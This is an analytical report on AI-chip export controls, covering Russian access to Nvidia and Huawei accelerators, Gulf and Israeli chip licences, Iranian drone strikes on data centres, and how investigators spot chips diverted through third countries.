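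Nvidia also dominated sales, with about 84% of the accelerators sold in Russia in 2025, according to the Russian analysts TAdviser, cited in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* (2026). The most popular model was the RTX 4060, a modest gaming card, so the percentage reflects buyers' habits more than computing power.

Price may partly explain this loyalty. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about US$20,000, or US$40,000 per H100-equivalent. In the Mumbai case, Russian buyers paid about US$32,500 per H100, including the server. The 950PR is probably much cheaper, since Huawei's expected revenue averages only about US$8,000 per chip across the Ascend range. A Russian buyer could save money with it, but only at close to the Chinese domestic price.

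An older case suggests that US sanctions can make a Chinese supplier more willing to sell to Russia. In late 2022 the Chinese government barred exports of processors from Loongson, a Chinese CPU designer, because of their strategic importance. Supplies to Russia resumed in 2023, after Washington had blacklisted Loongson. The head of a Russian industry consortium said in Kommersant's *Возвращение блудного Loongson* that fear of sanctions had caused the earlier restrictions and that the blacklisting removed that fear. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, so it has less to fear from another listing than a company like Alibaba. But the resumed trade began with only about 100 processors, and Loongson did not have a customer like ByteDance taking priority over Russia.

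### The October proposal on foreign GPUs

On 12 October 2026 a working group under a Russian government subcommission proposed letting state bodies and operators of critical infrastructure use foreign GPUs for AI. The most important facilities, in areas such as energy and banking, may use only "trusted" equipment from an official register, and the group found that the register had too few Russian GPUs powerful enough for AI work. CNews reports that, under the proposal, the industry ministry would first have to confirm that no suitable Russian product existed, and the operator would have to declare the foreign equipment and agree extra security measures with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

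The proposal is not law, and the digital ministry said it had not received it by that date. Ivan Pokrovsky, who heads an association of Russian electronics makers, objected that the proposal put the spread of AI ahead of the security of critical systems. He said several Russian companies already offered GPUs or other AI processors that could meet many of the facilities' real needs, even if they could not match Nvidia's. His members would lose protected customers under the exemption, but he is right that a power station may not need the best chip available.

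The exemption would end once the register included Russian accelerators that could run large models and were as good as the best foreign ones, so it could last indefinitely. The group also discussed problems with Nvidia drivers on Russian operating systems, which suggests that it expected operators to keep using Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones.

### Why Russia can't make its own

Element, Russia's largest electronics producer, makes roughly half of the country's microelectronics, mainly parts for defence and industry. Sberbank bought 41.9% of it in January 2026 for about US$356 million (Tom's Hardware, *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, 2026). Element's best-known factory, Mikron, makes chips for products such as bank cards and transport tickets on 180- and 90-nanometre processes. These numbers once roughly matched the size of a chip's smallest features, and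 a lower number still means that more transistors fit in the same area. Russia aims to reach 65 nanometres by 2030, about 25 years after the world's leading factories did.

A 65-nanometre accelerator with as many transistors as Nvidia's H100 would need slightly more silicon than a whole 200-millimetre wafer, the size Mikron uses. Nvidia's GTX 280, a graphics card sold in 2008, had a 65-nanometre chip with 1.4 billion transistors on 576 square millimetres. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 33,000 square millimetres. A manufacturer would have to split the design into about 40 of the largest chips its machines could print, and every link between them would add delay and use electricity.

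Power consumption would be just as bad. The GTX 280 did about 0.93 trillion 32-bit operations a second and drew 236 watts, so matching an H100's ordinary 32-bit speed would take 72 cards drawing 17 kilowatts, compared with 700 watts for the H100. A modern design would use old transistors more efficiently than Nvidia did in 2008, especially for 16-bit arithmetic, but not enough to close that gap. Russia also has no manufacturer of high-bandwidth memory. A 65-nanometre factory would still be useful for making chips for missiles, cars and industrial controls, and the 2030 target makes more sense for those products.

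Russian companies can design better chips than Russian factories can make. Before 2022, TSMC made central processors, not accelerators, for Baikal Electronics and for MCST, which designs the Elbrus line. TSMC then stopped serving both companies, and in 2023 the founder of another Russian design firm told Kommersant that Russian companies still could not get their designs made abroad. The Irtysh processor, which a Russian company markets as its own, is based on a Loongson design and is not an accelerator either.

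Baikal now plans a server accelerator, the Baikal-AI-D1000, for 2029 or 2030. According to CNews, it is meant to perform 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, have 48 to 64 gigabytes of memory and cost about US$10,000. If that speed is for dense data, the chip would have a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100 and the same as that of the planned Ascend 950. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years, its best product in 2030 will be about 100 times as fast as Baikal's. Baikal also promises compatibility with CUDA, which would solve part of the software problem. But the design is far too dense for a 65-nanometre process, and the most likely foreign manufacturer is SMIC, where Baikal would compete with Huawei for capacity.

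### Why the Gulf has stayed with Nvidia

Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent already have a large presence in the Gulf. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) describes Chinese data centres, telecom networks and smart-city systems in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain. But the region's AI projects run on advanced American chips under US licences, and most of the UAE's access to them depends on Nvidia, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026).

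American conditions explain much of that difference. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* notes that earlier US administrations held back technology from the UAE because they feared it would leak to China. G42 dropped its Chinese hardware suppliers under US pressure. A Gulf company that bought Ascends could harm its next licence application, and it might also break US law by using them, since BIS warned in May 2025 that some Chinese accelerators had involved export violations. Even a small Ascend order would not be worth the risk for G42, whose licence-free status expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it.

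Huawei couldn't supply the Gulf's largest projects. Its 950PR chip uses about 600 watts, and the rest of the server and its cooling might use as much again. A one-gigawatt data centre would therefore need about 830,000 of the chips, more than the company's target for the whole of 2026. Huawei could more realistically fill smaller orders, such as a few thousand chips for a government that wants some outside American control. Gulf states can also run open-weight Chinese models on their American chips, so they don't need Huawei hardware to use Chinese AI.

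### Two views of the long run

Some analysts think the controls are pushing Russia into a Chinese supply chain that Western governments can't control. Allen Maggard of C4ADS, a Washington security research group, told Tom's Hardware that restrictions were driving Russia towards Chinese computing hardware, though he thought cost would too. His colleague Mishel Kondi notes that China's drive for self-sufficiency dates back at least to its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, seven years before the AI chip controls. Lifting the controls would therefore probably not end that drive. Relying on Chinese chips would also make Russia dependent on China, which could refuse to supply spare parts or software updates, just as Nvidia did.

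Others argue that China will have few chips to spare for years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, their total computing power as a share of Nvidia's would fall from 4% to 2%. China's continued use of American chips also suggests scarcity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects US-designed chips to provide about 65% of the computing power available to China in 2027, through imports, smuggling and foreign cloud services. Companies that go to such lengths to get Nvidia chips would presumably buy any Ascend chips that Huawei could offer them.

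But Huawei wouldn't need to match Nvidia's output to supply Russia, whose total stock of AI chips is perhaps 12,600 H100-equivalents. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems that use its Ascend 910C chip. If most of these are CloudMatrix 384s, about 42 of them would match Russia's stock. The table shows what Russia would get from 1% of Huawei's output under Epoch AI's scenarios.

| Scenario | Huawei's annual output (H100-equivalents) | 1% of output | Compared with Russia's stock |
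|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 8,800 | 70% |
| 2028, Chinese memory only | about 1 million | 10,000 | 80% |
| 2028, with implausibly large memory smuggling | 11 million | 110,000 | 9 times |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 120,000–180,000 | 10–14 times |

Scarcity therefore delays Russia's purchases but doesn't make them impossible. Sberbank needs a few thousand chips a year, and Beijing could order Huawei to supply them without greatly reducing ByteDance's supply. There was no public sign that it had done so by November 2026, although Putin and Xi Jinping had signed a declaration in May calling for closer cooperation on AI. To supply enough chips to train leading models in Russia, China would need something like the growth in the 2030 scenario.

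The figure to watch is how many silicon wafers CXMT, China's main memory maker, devotes to high-bandwidth memory each month. Epoch AI uses forecasts of 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. If CXMT reaches these levels early and SMIC can make enough working processors to match, Huawei could have chips to export before 2030. Shorter delivery times and falling prices for Huawei's Ascend chips in China would show that domestic buyers were no longer taking all of them.

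Washington can also affect how long Russia waits for Huawei's Ascend chips. Its November 2026 limits on rented computing power gave Chinese laboratories another reason to buy Ascends. But in the same week it approved sales of American chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026). Beijing discouraged such imports earlier in the year. If it now allows them, Huawei's customers will need fewer Ascends and Russia may not have to wait as long.

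## Checking what the Gulf states and Israel have been allowed to buy

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced plans for more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel, a week after the United States had promised Qatar up to 300,000. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) adds the two figures together, but neither measures how many chips the country has. Qatar's figure is a ceiling on future US approvals, and Israel's is Nvidia's forecast of its own sales.

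News reports on the region tend to run together four figures:

- **Announced:** what a government or company says it plans to buy or build, often by 2030.
- **Licensed:** what BIS has authorised exporters to ship.
- **Delivered:** what has physically arrived.
- **Running:** what has power, cooling and network connections, and is doing work for someone.

Official records on China show how much these can differ. In November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish licence data that BIS normally keeps secret. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved 879,868. The big approved orders, including 75,000 of Nvidia's H200s for Alibaba, were still marked "not shipped". Nobody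 has published such records for the Gulf, so most of the right-hand half of this table has little information.

| Country, as of 1 December 2026 | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus and a reported 500,000 chips a year (May 2025) | US firms, several billion dollars' worth (October 2025); G42, up to 35,000 GB300s (November 2025); listed buyers exempt since 10 July 2026 | No total; Microsoft had about 6,800 H100-equivalents by November 2025 | No total; first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE unconfirmed in late October 2026 |
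| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips, some of them for sites in the US (November 2025) | Humain, up to 35,000 GB300s (November 2025) | Some, no count | Nvidia and AMD systems live by September 2026, no count |
| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 (23 November 2026) | Promised, no individual licence made public | No count | No count |
| Israel | More than 200,000 chips by 2030 (30 November 2026) | An ordinary sale needs no licence | No count | No count |

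### The United Arab Emirates

President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the UAE's plan in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a ten-square-mile campus with 5 gigawatts of data centres, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a project of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Press reports at the time, citing unnamed people, said the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42. That many chips would fill roughly a gigawatt of new data centres every year, so the figure was aspirational from the start.

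The first licences under the framework went to American companies. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported in October that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for customers including Oracle. The only useful count comes from Microsoft, which said in early November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s in the UAE and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. At 0.315 H100s per A100, that is about 6,800 H100-equivalents delivered and another 19,000 licensed.

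The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* of 19 November 2025 authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, a version of Nvidia's B300 that comes in large racks, subject to conditions. The July 2026 exemption made this limit obsolete for G42, so the company no longer has a licensed total and deliveries are the only figure left to check.

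The state of Stargate UAE in late 2026 was hard to establish. In June, a promotional article in Khaleej Times, *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026), said the first phase should be complete in the third quarter. On 27 October, Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) said the first 200 megawatts were due by the end of the year but progress was unclear. The project may also lack its main customer, OpenAI. Officials had presented the company as the first tenant, eventually taking a fifth of the 5-gigawatt campus. But people familiar with the matter said in September that it still hadn't signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). OpenAI didn't respond to the Journal.

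### What 35,000 GB300s amount to

By Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 chip does about 2,500 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100:

35,000 × 2,500 ÷ 989 ≈ 88,000 H100-equivalents

This is about seven times the middle estimate of Russia's total stock. If one owner ran all the chips as a single cluster for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 13 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

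The total depends on how the chips are compared and counted. Using the B300's 3.54-fold advantage at 4-bit precision instead of its 16-bit speed would raise the total to 124,000 H100-equivalents. "GB300" is also Nvidia's name for a module with one central processor and two of these AI chips, so every figure here would double if the Commerce Department meant modules. Its wording, "Blackwell chips (GB300s)", suggests that it counted single AI chips.

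For the electricity, Humain's own orders provide a ratio. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) and EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) cover an order that includes about 6,000 B300s in 14 megawatts, or 2.33 kilowatts per chip:

35,000 × 2.33 kilowatts ≈ 82 megawatts

A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, uses a rounder figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which means G42's approved chips would need 70 megawatts. Either way, they would have filled less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts and under 2% of the full campus. The other chips had to come through American tenants' licences or a later rule change, which did happen.

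Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025) values the November approvals at an estimated $1 billion. Globes' *Nvidia Israel to benefit from huge Saudi deal* reports a Bank of America estimate of $700 million for 18,000 GB300s, or about $39,000 each. At that price, 35,000 chips would cost about $1.4 billion, so the $1 billion estimate is plausible for one company's share but not for all 70,000 chips.

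### Saudi Arabia

Humain has announced plans for far more chips than it has permission to buy. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund, PIF, launched the company in May 2025, and Nvidia agreed that month to supply it with 18,000 GB300s that year and about 200,000 more chips over five years. Six months later, Humain planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. That was 17 times the number it was authorised to buy on the same day, though some of the 600,000 are for data centres in the United States and need no export licence. Humain also planned a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia for Elon Musk's xAI, which would hold more than 200,000 B300s.

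The October 2026 orders are much smaller and more believable. They cover about 27,000 chips drawing 84 megawatts. The 6,000 B300s are due in the last quarter of 2026, and about 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are due from mid-2027. In the same month, Humain said it was aiming for 1.7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, of which the Nvidia orders would fill 5%.

The order for 27,000 chips may exceed the licence, which covers the *equivalent* of 35,000 GB300s. The B300s use about 6,000 of that allowance, leaving 29,000 for the 21,000 Rubins. If each Rubin counts as more than 1.4 GB300s, Humain would need a further approval or a customer with its own licence. Nvidia's specifications put a Rubin well above that ratio. The AMD systems Humain already runs presumably count against the limit too. No one had announced a larger Saudi authorisation by 1 December 2026, when the Wall Street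 Journal still reported a limit of 35,000.

TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reports that Humain's B300 cloud was already serving Saudi government and business customers around the beginning of September. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) carries the companies' announcement that AMD's MI355X accelerators were also live. Neither article gives the number of chips. The large B300 delivery had not yet arrived, so the cloud could have started with a few hundred.

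A shortage of money may limit Humain before export licences do. In November 2026 the state oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, leaving PIF with 51% (EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026)). At $39,000 a chip, that sum would buy about 67,000 GB300s, with nothing left for buildings or power. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted in the article, says Saudi Arabia may be lining up its state companies behind one industry, or Humain may be struggling to attract private money. Humain now wants to sign up customers first and borrow against their contracts. This is sensible, but the gigawatts it has announced therefore depend on customers it has mostly not yet found.

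### Qatar and Israel

When the Commerce Department approved the exports to G42 and Humain in 2025, it said it "has authorized" them. In *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department said only that it "has agreed to authorize" up to 300,000 chips through 2028. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI.) Qatar is in Country Group D:4, so exporters still need licences, and BIS could issue them in batches and stop if it had concerns. The Wall Street Journal and others report the 300,000 as approved, which fairly describes the political agreement, but it is too early to count the chips as licensed.

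The announcement also doesn't specify the chip model. If all 300,000 were H200s, Qatar would get 300,000 H100-equivalents. With GB300s it would get about 760,000, and with Rubins even more. Power requirements narrow the range a little. At 2.33 kilowatts each, 300,000 B300s would need 700 megawatts, and the same number of Rubins, at the 3.33 kilowatts implied by Humain's order, would need a gigawatt. Unless sites of that size are under construction in Qatar by 2027, data center capacity will limit Qatar more than the 300,000-chip ceiling.

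Israel needs no comparable deal because its place in Country Group A:6 exempts ordinary sales. Four cloud companies are carrying out the expansion: Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI. Wrobel, in *Nvidia and partners to deploy over 200,000 AI chips at data centers*, writes that they "have bought" the chips, but delivery runs through 2030, so "ordered" is probably more accurate for the later years. World Israel News' *Nvidia says more than 200,000 GPUs to be deployed at AI sites* (2026) gives the most specific number, reporting that SDS AI is adding 30,240 Rubins during 2027. That is exactly 420 racks of 72, the unit in which Nvidia sells its large Rubin systems, so it looks like a real order rather than a target.

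JNS's *NVIDIA to deploy more than 200,000 GPUs across Israeli AI data centers* cites estimates that the project would use 450 to 500 megawatts and cost up to $30 billion. Nvidia hasn't confirmed these estimates. The power estimate looks low if most of the chips are Rubins, since 200,000 of them would need about 670 megawatts, compared with about 470 for the same number of B300s. Wrobel's estimate of "several billion dollars" may be consistent with the $30 billion, since Bank of America's figures put 200,000 chips at about $7 billion and the larger sum may include land, buildings and power.

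Israel also has an official target of 300,000 AI chips, about 100,000 of them for universities, government, defence and startups. JNS notes that the target has no budget or timetable. Adding it to Nvidia's 200,000 would presumably count most of the same chips twice. The Straits Times' *Nvidia unveils plans for AI factory build-out in Israel by 2030* reports that Israel has around 25 data centres of all kinds and another 20 planned or under construction, so part of the space for the chips has yet to be built.

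### Who owns, runs and rents the chips

When a country is said to "have access" to 100,000 chips, its government may own them, or American companies may have installed them there and rent them to customers elsewhere. The deals differ considerably in who owns the chips and who uses them.

| Chips | Owner | Who runs the site | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms in the UAE | Mainly the US firms, as far as is known | G42 builds; US companies share in operation | US cloud giants and approved cloud providers |
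| G42's 35,000 | G42 | G42 and partners | Not published |
| Humain's orders | Humain for its own cloud; unclear for large tenants | Humain; DataVolt at the Oxagon site | Saudi state and business customers, an unnamed US client |
| Qatar, up to 100,000 | QAI, the state AI company | Not published | Not published |
| Qatar, up to 200,000 | Not published | US companies | Not published |
| Israel | The four cloud companies | The cloud companies, in leased space | Mainly Israeli startups, companies and researchers |

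For Qatar, the Commerce Department reserves 200,000 chips for data centres "operated by" US companies. The Wall Street Journal describes these centres as owned by US companies, but the official text covers only operation. An American operator decides whose staff enter the machine room and which customers get accounts, even if a Qatari fund owns the building and the servers, whereas an American owner who leaves operation to a local contractor has much less day-to-day control.

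The chain from licensee to user can be longer, as at Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The infrastructure company DataVolt is developing a site there with Humain, and will own and run it. Nebius, a cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts of the site's capacity from the end of 2027, which it will rent to its own customers. Anyone who wants to know who uses a chip there therefore has to ask Nebius, which is neither the licensee nor the site's owner. The 50 megawatts that Humain has set aside for an unnamed American client appear to be separate, since those chips should start arriving months earlier.

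Little is public about the conditions. The Commerce Department lists "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and Humain, which BIS is to monitor. For Qatar, it specifies limits on physical and remote access, along with know-your-customer checks, which require a cloud provider to establish who its clients are before serving them. The 2025 press release on the UAE campus mentions similar checks. NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, a Bloomberg report, says that the bilateral agreements contain terms against diversion to adversary states, but Bloomberg's sources wouldn't describe the security conditions on the chips. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the terms of Microsoft's licences "very strict".

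Outsiders cannot judge whether a company complies with secret terms. The Middle East Institute's memo supports the deals but asks Washington to publish its requirements, mainly so that companies know what to build. Publication would also help critics, who could then argue about the actual standard for, say, a foreign customer who wants 10,000 chips for three months. Israel has no published deal conditions. General US rules on end users and resale still apply to the four cloud companies, but there is no licence to which BIS could have attached reporting duties.

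### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42, whose businesses range from spacecraft to a national genomics project. G42 once relied partly on Huawei equipment, which worried American officials because a supplier that maintains hardware can learn a lot about the systems around it. Around 2024, under US pressure, G42 told members of Congress that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement that gave both governments security assurances about the partnership.

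G42 calls its current compliance framework the Regulated Technology Environment. The company describes it as a set of controls, aligned with US export rules, on who can access the hardware and what they can do with it. These controls are more useful than a promise not to resell the chips, since a Chinese customer could use the chips remotely through an account in Abu Dhabi. But no independent audit of the framework is public, and G42's commitments apply only to G42, not to MGX, the investment company that Tahnoon also backs.

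Humain had less to undo, having started in 2025, and it has publicly vowed not to buy from Huawei.

### The dispute over supplying the Gulf

Opponents of the deals worry mainly about China. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that some Trump administration officials had raised the risk that Gulf computing power could end up helping the Chinese military. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, explains that licences for G42 were contentious partly because it might serve Chinese customers. When BIS dropped the licence requirement in July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected for the same reason. She cited "reported concerns" about diversion rather than a particular shipment. There is no publicly known case of chips going from an approved Gulf project to China, but this is limited reassurance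 because most of the chips have only recently arrived or haven't arrived yet.

US approval of chip sales to China weakens this objection, because a Chinese company that can lawfully buy H200s has less reason to get them through Abu Dhabi. But the GB300 and Rubin chips going to the Gulf are much more powerful than any approved for China, so Chinese companies still have a reason to seek those chips there.

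Warren also says that the "UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democratic congresswoman, said the arrangement looked like a possible "illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denies any conflict of interest (The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*). Whatever the truth, the allegation is hard to dispel while the security terms stay secret, because outsiders can't see whether G42 met the standard required of less well-connected companies.

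A third worry is that the most advanced computing will move out of reach of American law and protection. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove it could keep a data centre secure. The danger here is that someone could steal a leading model's weights, which are only files, rather than the chips.

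The size of the shift depends on which figure is used. G42's 35,000 GB300s have about 8% of the computing power of one of the two largest American sites, which average roughly 1.06 million H100-equivalents each. Qatar would have about 70% if it bought GB300s up to its ceiling. At the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, the full 5-gigawatt campus would hold 2.5 million chips and have about six times the computing power of one of those American sites. Critics who say frontier computing is leaving the United States are referring to chips that have been announced but not delivered.

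Supporters answer that conditional supply ties the Gulf to American rules. The Middle East Institute argues in its memo that the approvals keep the region "anchored to the American technology stack" and give other countries a reason to prefer US suppliers to Chinese ones. The Emirati side stresses trust built over years. The UAE's ambassador in Washington presents the licence as the result of sustained engagement between the governments (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*). G42 says it will match in the United States whatever it builds in the UAE, and BIS cites a similar Emirati commitment.

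There is good evidence that the bargain worked before the chips arrived. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and Humain promised never to use it, both while they still needed permission to buy chips. The leverage weakens once a company has its chips, but it does not disappear, because the company will need newer ones within a few years.

This makes the July 2026 exemption harder to defend than the 2025 licences. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the administration would no longer have room to debate companies like G42. Reuters also notes that the UAE is the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. The remaining leverage is the expiry of G42's approval in April 2027, which works only if BIS is prepared to use it. Emirati officials have indicated that American investors will own most of G42 once it becomes a US company, but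 its servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, within range of Iranian drones.

### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites Amazon as reporting structural damage, power loss and water damage from the fire suppression systems. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military. Amazon declined to comment on that claim.

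Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network, so that customers can carry on if one fails. The UAE region has three, and the drones knocked out two of them at once. Amazon had not planned for this kind of failure. An attacker can choose to hit several distant buildings on the same day, while fires and power cuts rarely do.

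The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-September that Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, and that the company had told clients to move their data elsewhere and had given no date for finishing repairs. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that some customers have lost data for good. In July the Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). That claim comes from a combatant, and the damage has not been confirmed.

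These were ordinary cloud facilities, and no public count exists of the AI chips inside them. A large AI site would be more exposed, because putting the chips on a single campus suits training but also gives an enemy a single target. A bank can keep copies of its data in three cities at modest cost, but a spare set of G42's 35,000 GB300s would cost another $1.4 billion in chips alone.

Zanon cites a Reuters report on splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller, defended sites. A 200-megawatt site could still hold about 86,000 B300 chips, enough for serious training work, and customers who only run finished models would hardly notice the separation. The split would cost the UAE more for guards, air defence and duplicate grid connections, and would give BIS more buildings to inspect.

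War damage also complicates the count. If an owner reports that 500 servers burned, BIS needs serial numbers from the wreckage, since a destroyed server and a stolen one look the same on an inventory. It also needs someone who can safely reach the site. By September, Amazon's own repair crews had worked for six months without restoring full service.

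## Recognising chips diverted through third countries

Investigators rarely catch a diversion while it is happening. Most cases start with two records that should match but don't, such as one country's exports and another's imports, or a company's purchases and the size of its data centres. A mismatch helps investigators choose which of many lawful-looking sales to examine, but it doesn't prove an offence.

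### Signs in trade, company and building records

Suppose Malaysian customs records 1,000 AI servers leaving for Thailand, and Thai customs records 300 arriving. Most gaps like this have innocent causes. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value and exporters don't, goods may arrive in a later month, and the two countries' officers may choose different customs codes. A large gap that persists for one product on one route is harder to explain this way.

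Sometimes one country's records are enough to recognise diversion. In earlier work, C4ADS, a Washington security research group, found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips and then send similar hardware on. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. A web domain linked one exporter, Etron Vietnam, to one buyer, Suzhou Etron. In the Mumbai case, the two Indian exporters shared an address.

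A buyer's age and line of business can also be signs of diversion. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that prosecutors in Florida allege Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for exporting Nvidia chips. They told the court that 400 A100s reached China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. A property company has no obvious use for 400 A100s, just as a pharmaceutical company has none for a thousand Dell servers. But another defendant looked suitable on paper, because the indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia's chips (Fortune, 2025).

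Payment records can reveal that a buyer lied about where chips were going. According to The Wire China, the Texas company Hao Global bought 60 H100 boards from Lenovo for $10.8 million in October 2024 and told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. The real buyer was in Shenzhen. The US Department of Justice traced more than $50 million received by Hao Global and its owner back to China.

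The most useful check on a large purchase is whether the buyer has somewhere to install the chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The other 50,000 or so could be in boxes, in transit or at a site missing from the count. If they were running at an uncounted site, they would need about 100 megawatts, at roughly 2 kilowatts each, and a data centre of that size is hard to overlook. Tom's Hardware reports that American and Singaporean officials are examining whether Megaspeed passed chips to China.

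Prosecutors used the same reasoning against a Southeast Asian company that bought servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. They said the company "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it ordered. But a warehouse full of boxes can mislead an inspector. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that, according to prosecutors, the group filled the space with thousands of dummy servers. To tell real servers from dummies, someone has to switch the machines on or check their serial numbers.

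### War-critical goods reaching Russia

Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so Risinger and colleagues estimated its imports from other countries' reported exports. Their study for the first quarter of 2026 covers the 50 goods on the common high priority list. They used the UN's trade database, adding Chinese customs figures for January to October 2025. Countries with usable data have supplied 97–98% of Russia's total imports since at least 2010. However, the Emirati figures are missing and the Kazakh, Thai and Vietnamese ones are out of date, which makes diversion through those countries harder to detect.

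Direct sales to Russia from the sanctions coalition practically stopped after the invasion. Russia's reported imports of these goods fell to well under half their earlier level, then recovered in late 2022 as Chinese suppliers took over. China now accounts for about 75% of the reported trade. Still, the value of total imports was down by more than half for an extended period. The volume of imports probably fell further than their value, because buyers using middlemen pay more for each part.

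Russia found it hard to replace its supply of integrated circuits. The Netherlands had been its main supplier, and Dutch monthly sales rose from about $20 million in 2021 to $63 million that December, which looks like stockpiling. Hong Kong then became the largest source, but its sales hardly matched what Russia had bought from the Netherlands alone. Bearings and optical parts were easier to find elsewhere, notably in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand.

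The fall in imports is probably smaller than it looks. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts evasion. When they compared their results with individual Russian customs records, they found substantial trade that exporting countries, especially China and Hong Kong, hadn't reported. Hidden trade looks the same in their figures as trade that has stopped. In 2024, Feldstein and Brauer described Russian supplies of transistors and microprocessors as back at prewar levels. The two studies cover different goods and periods, but the halving is best cited alongside Feldstein and Brauer's finding.

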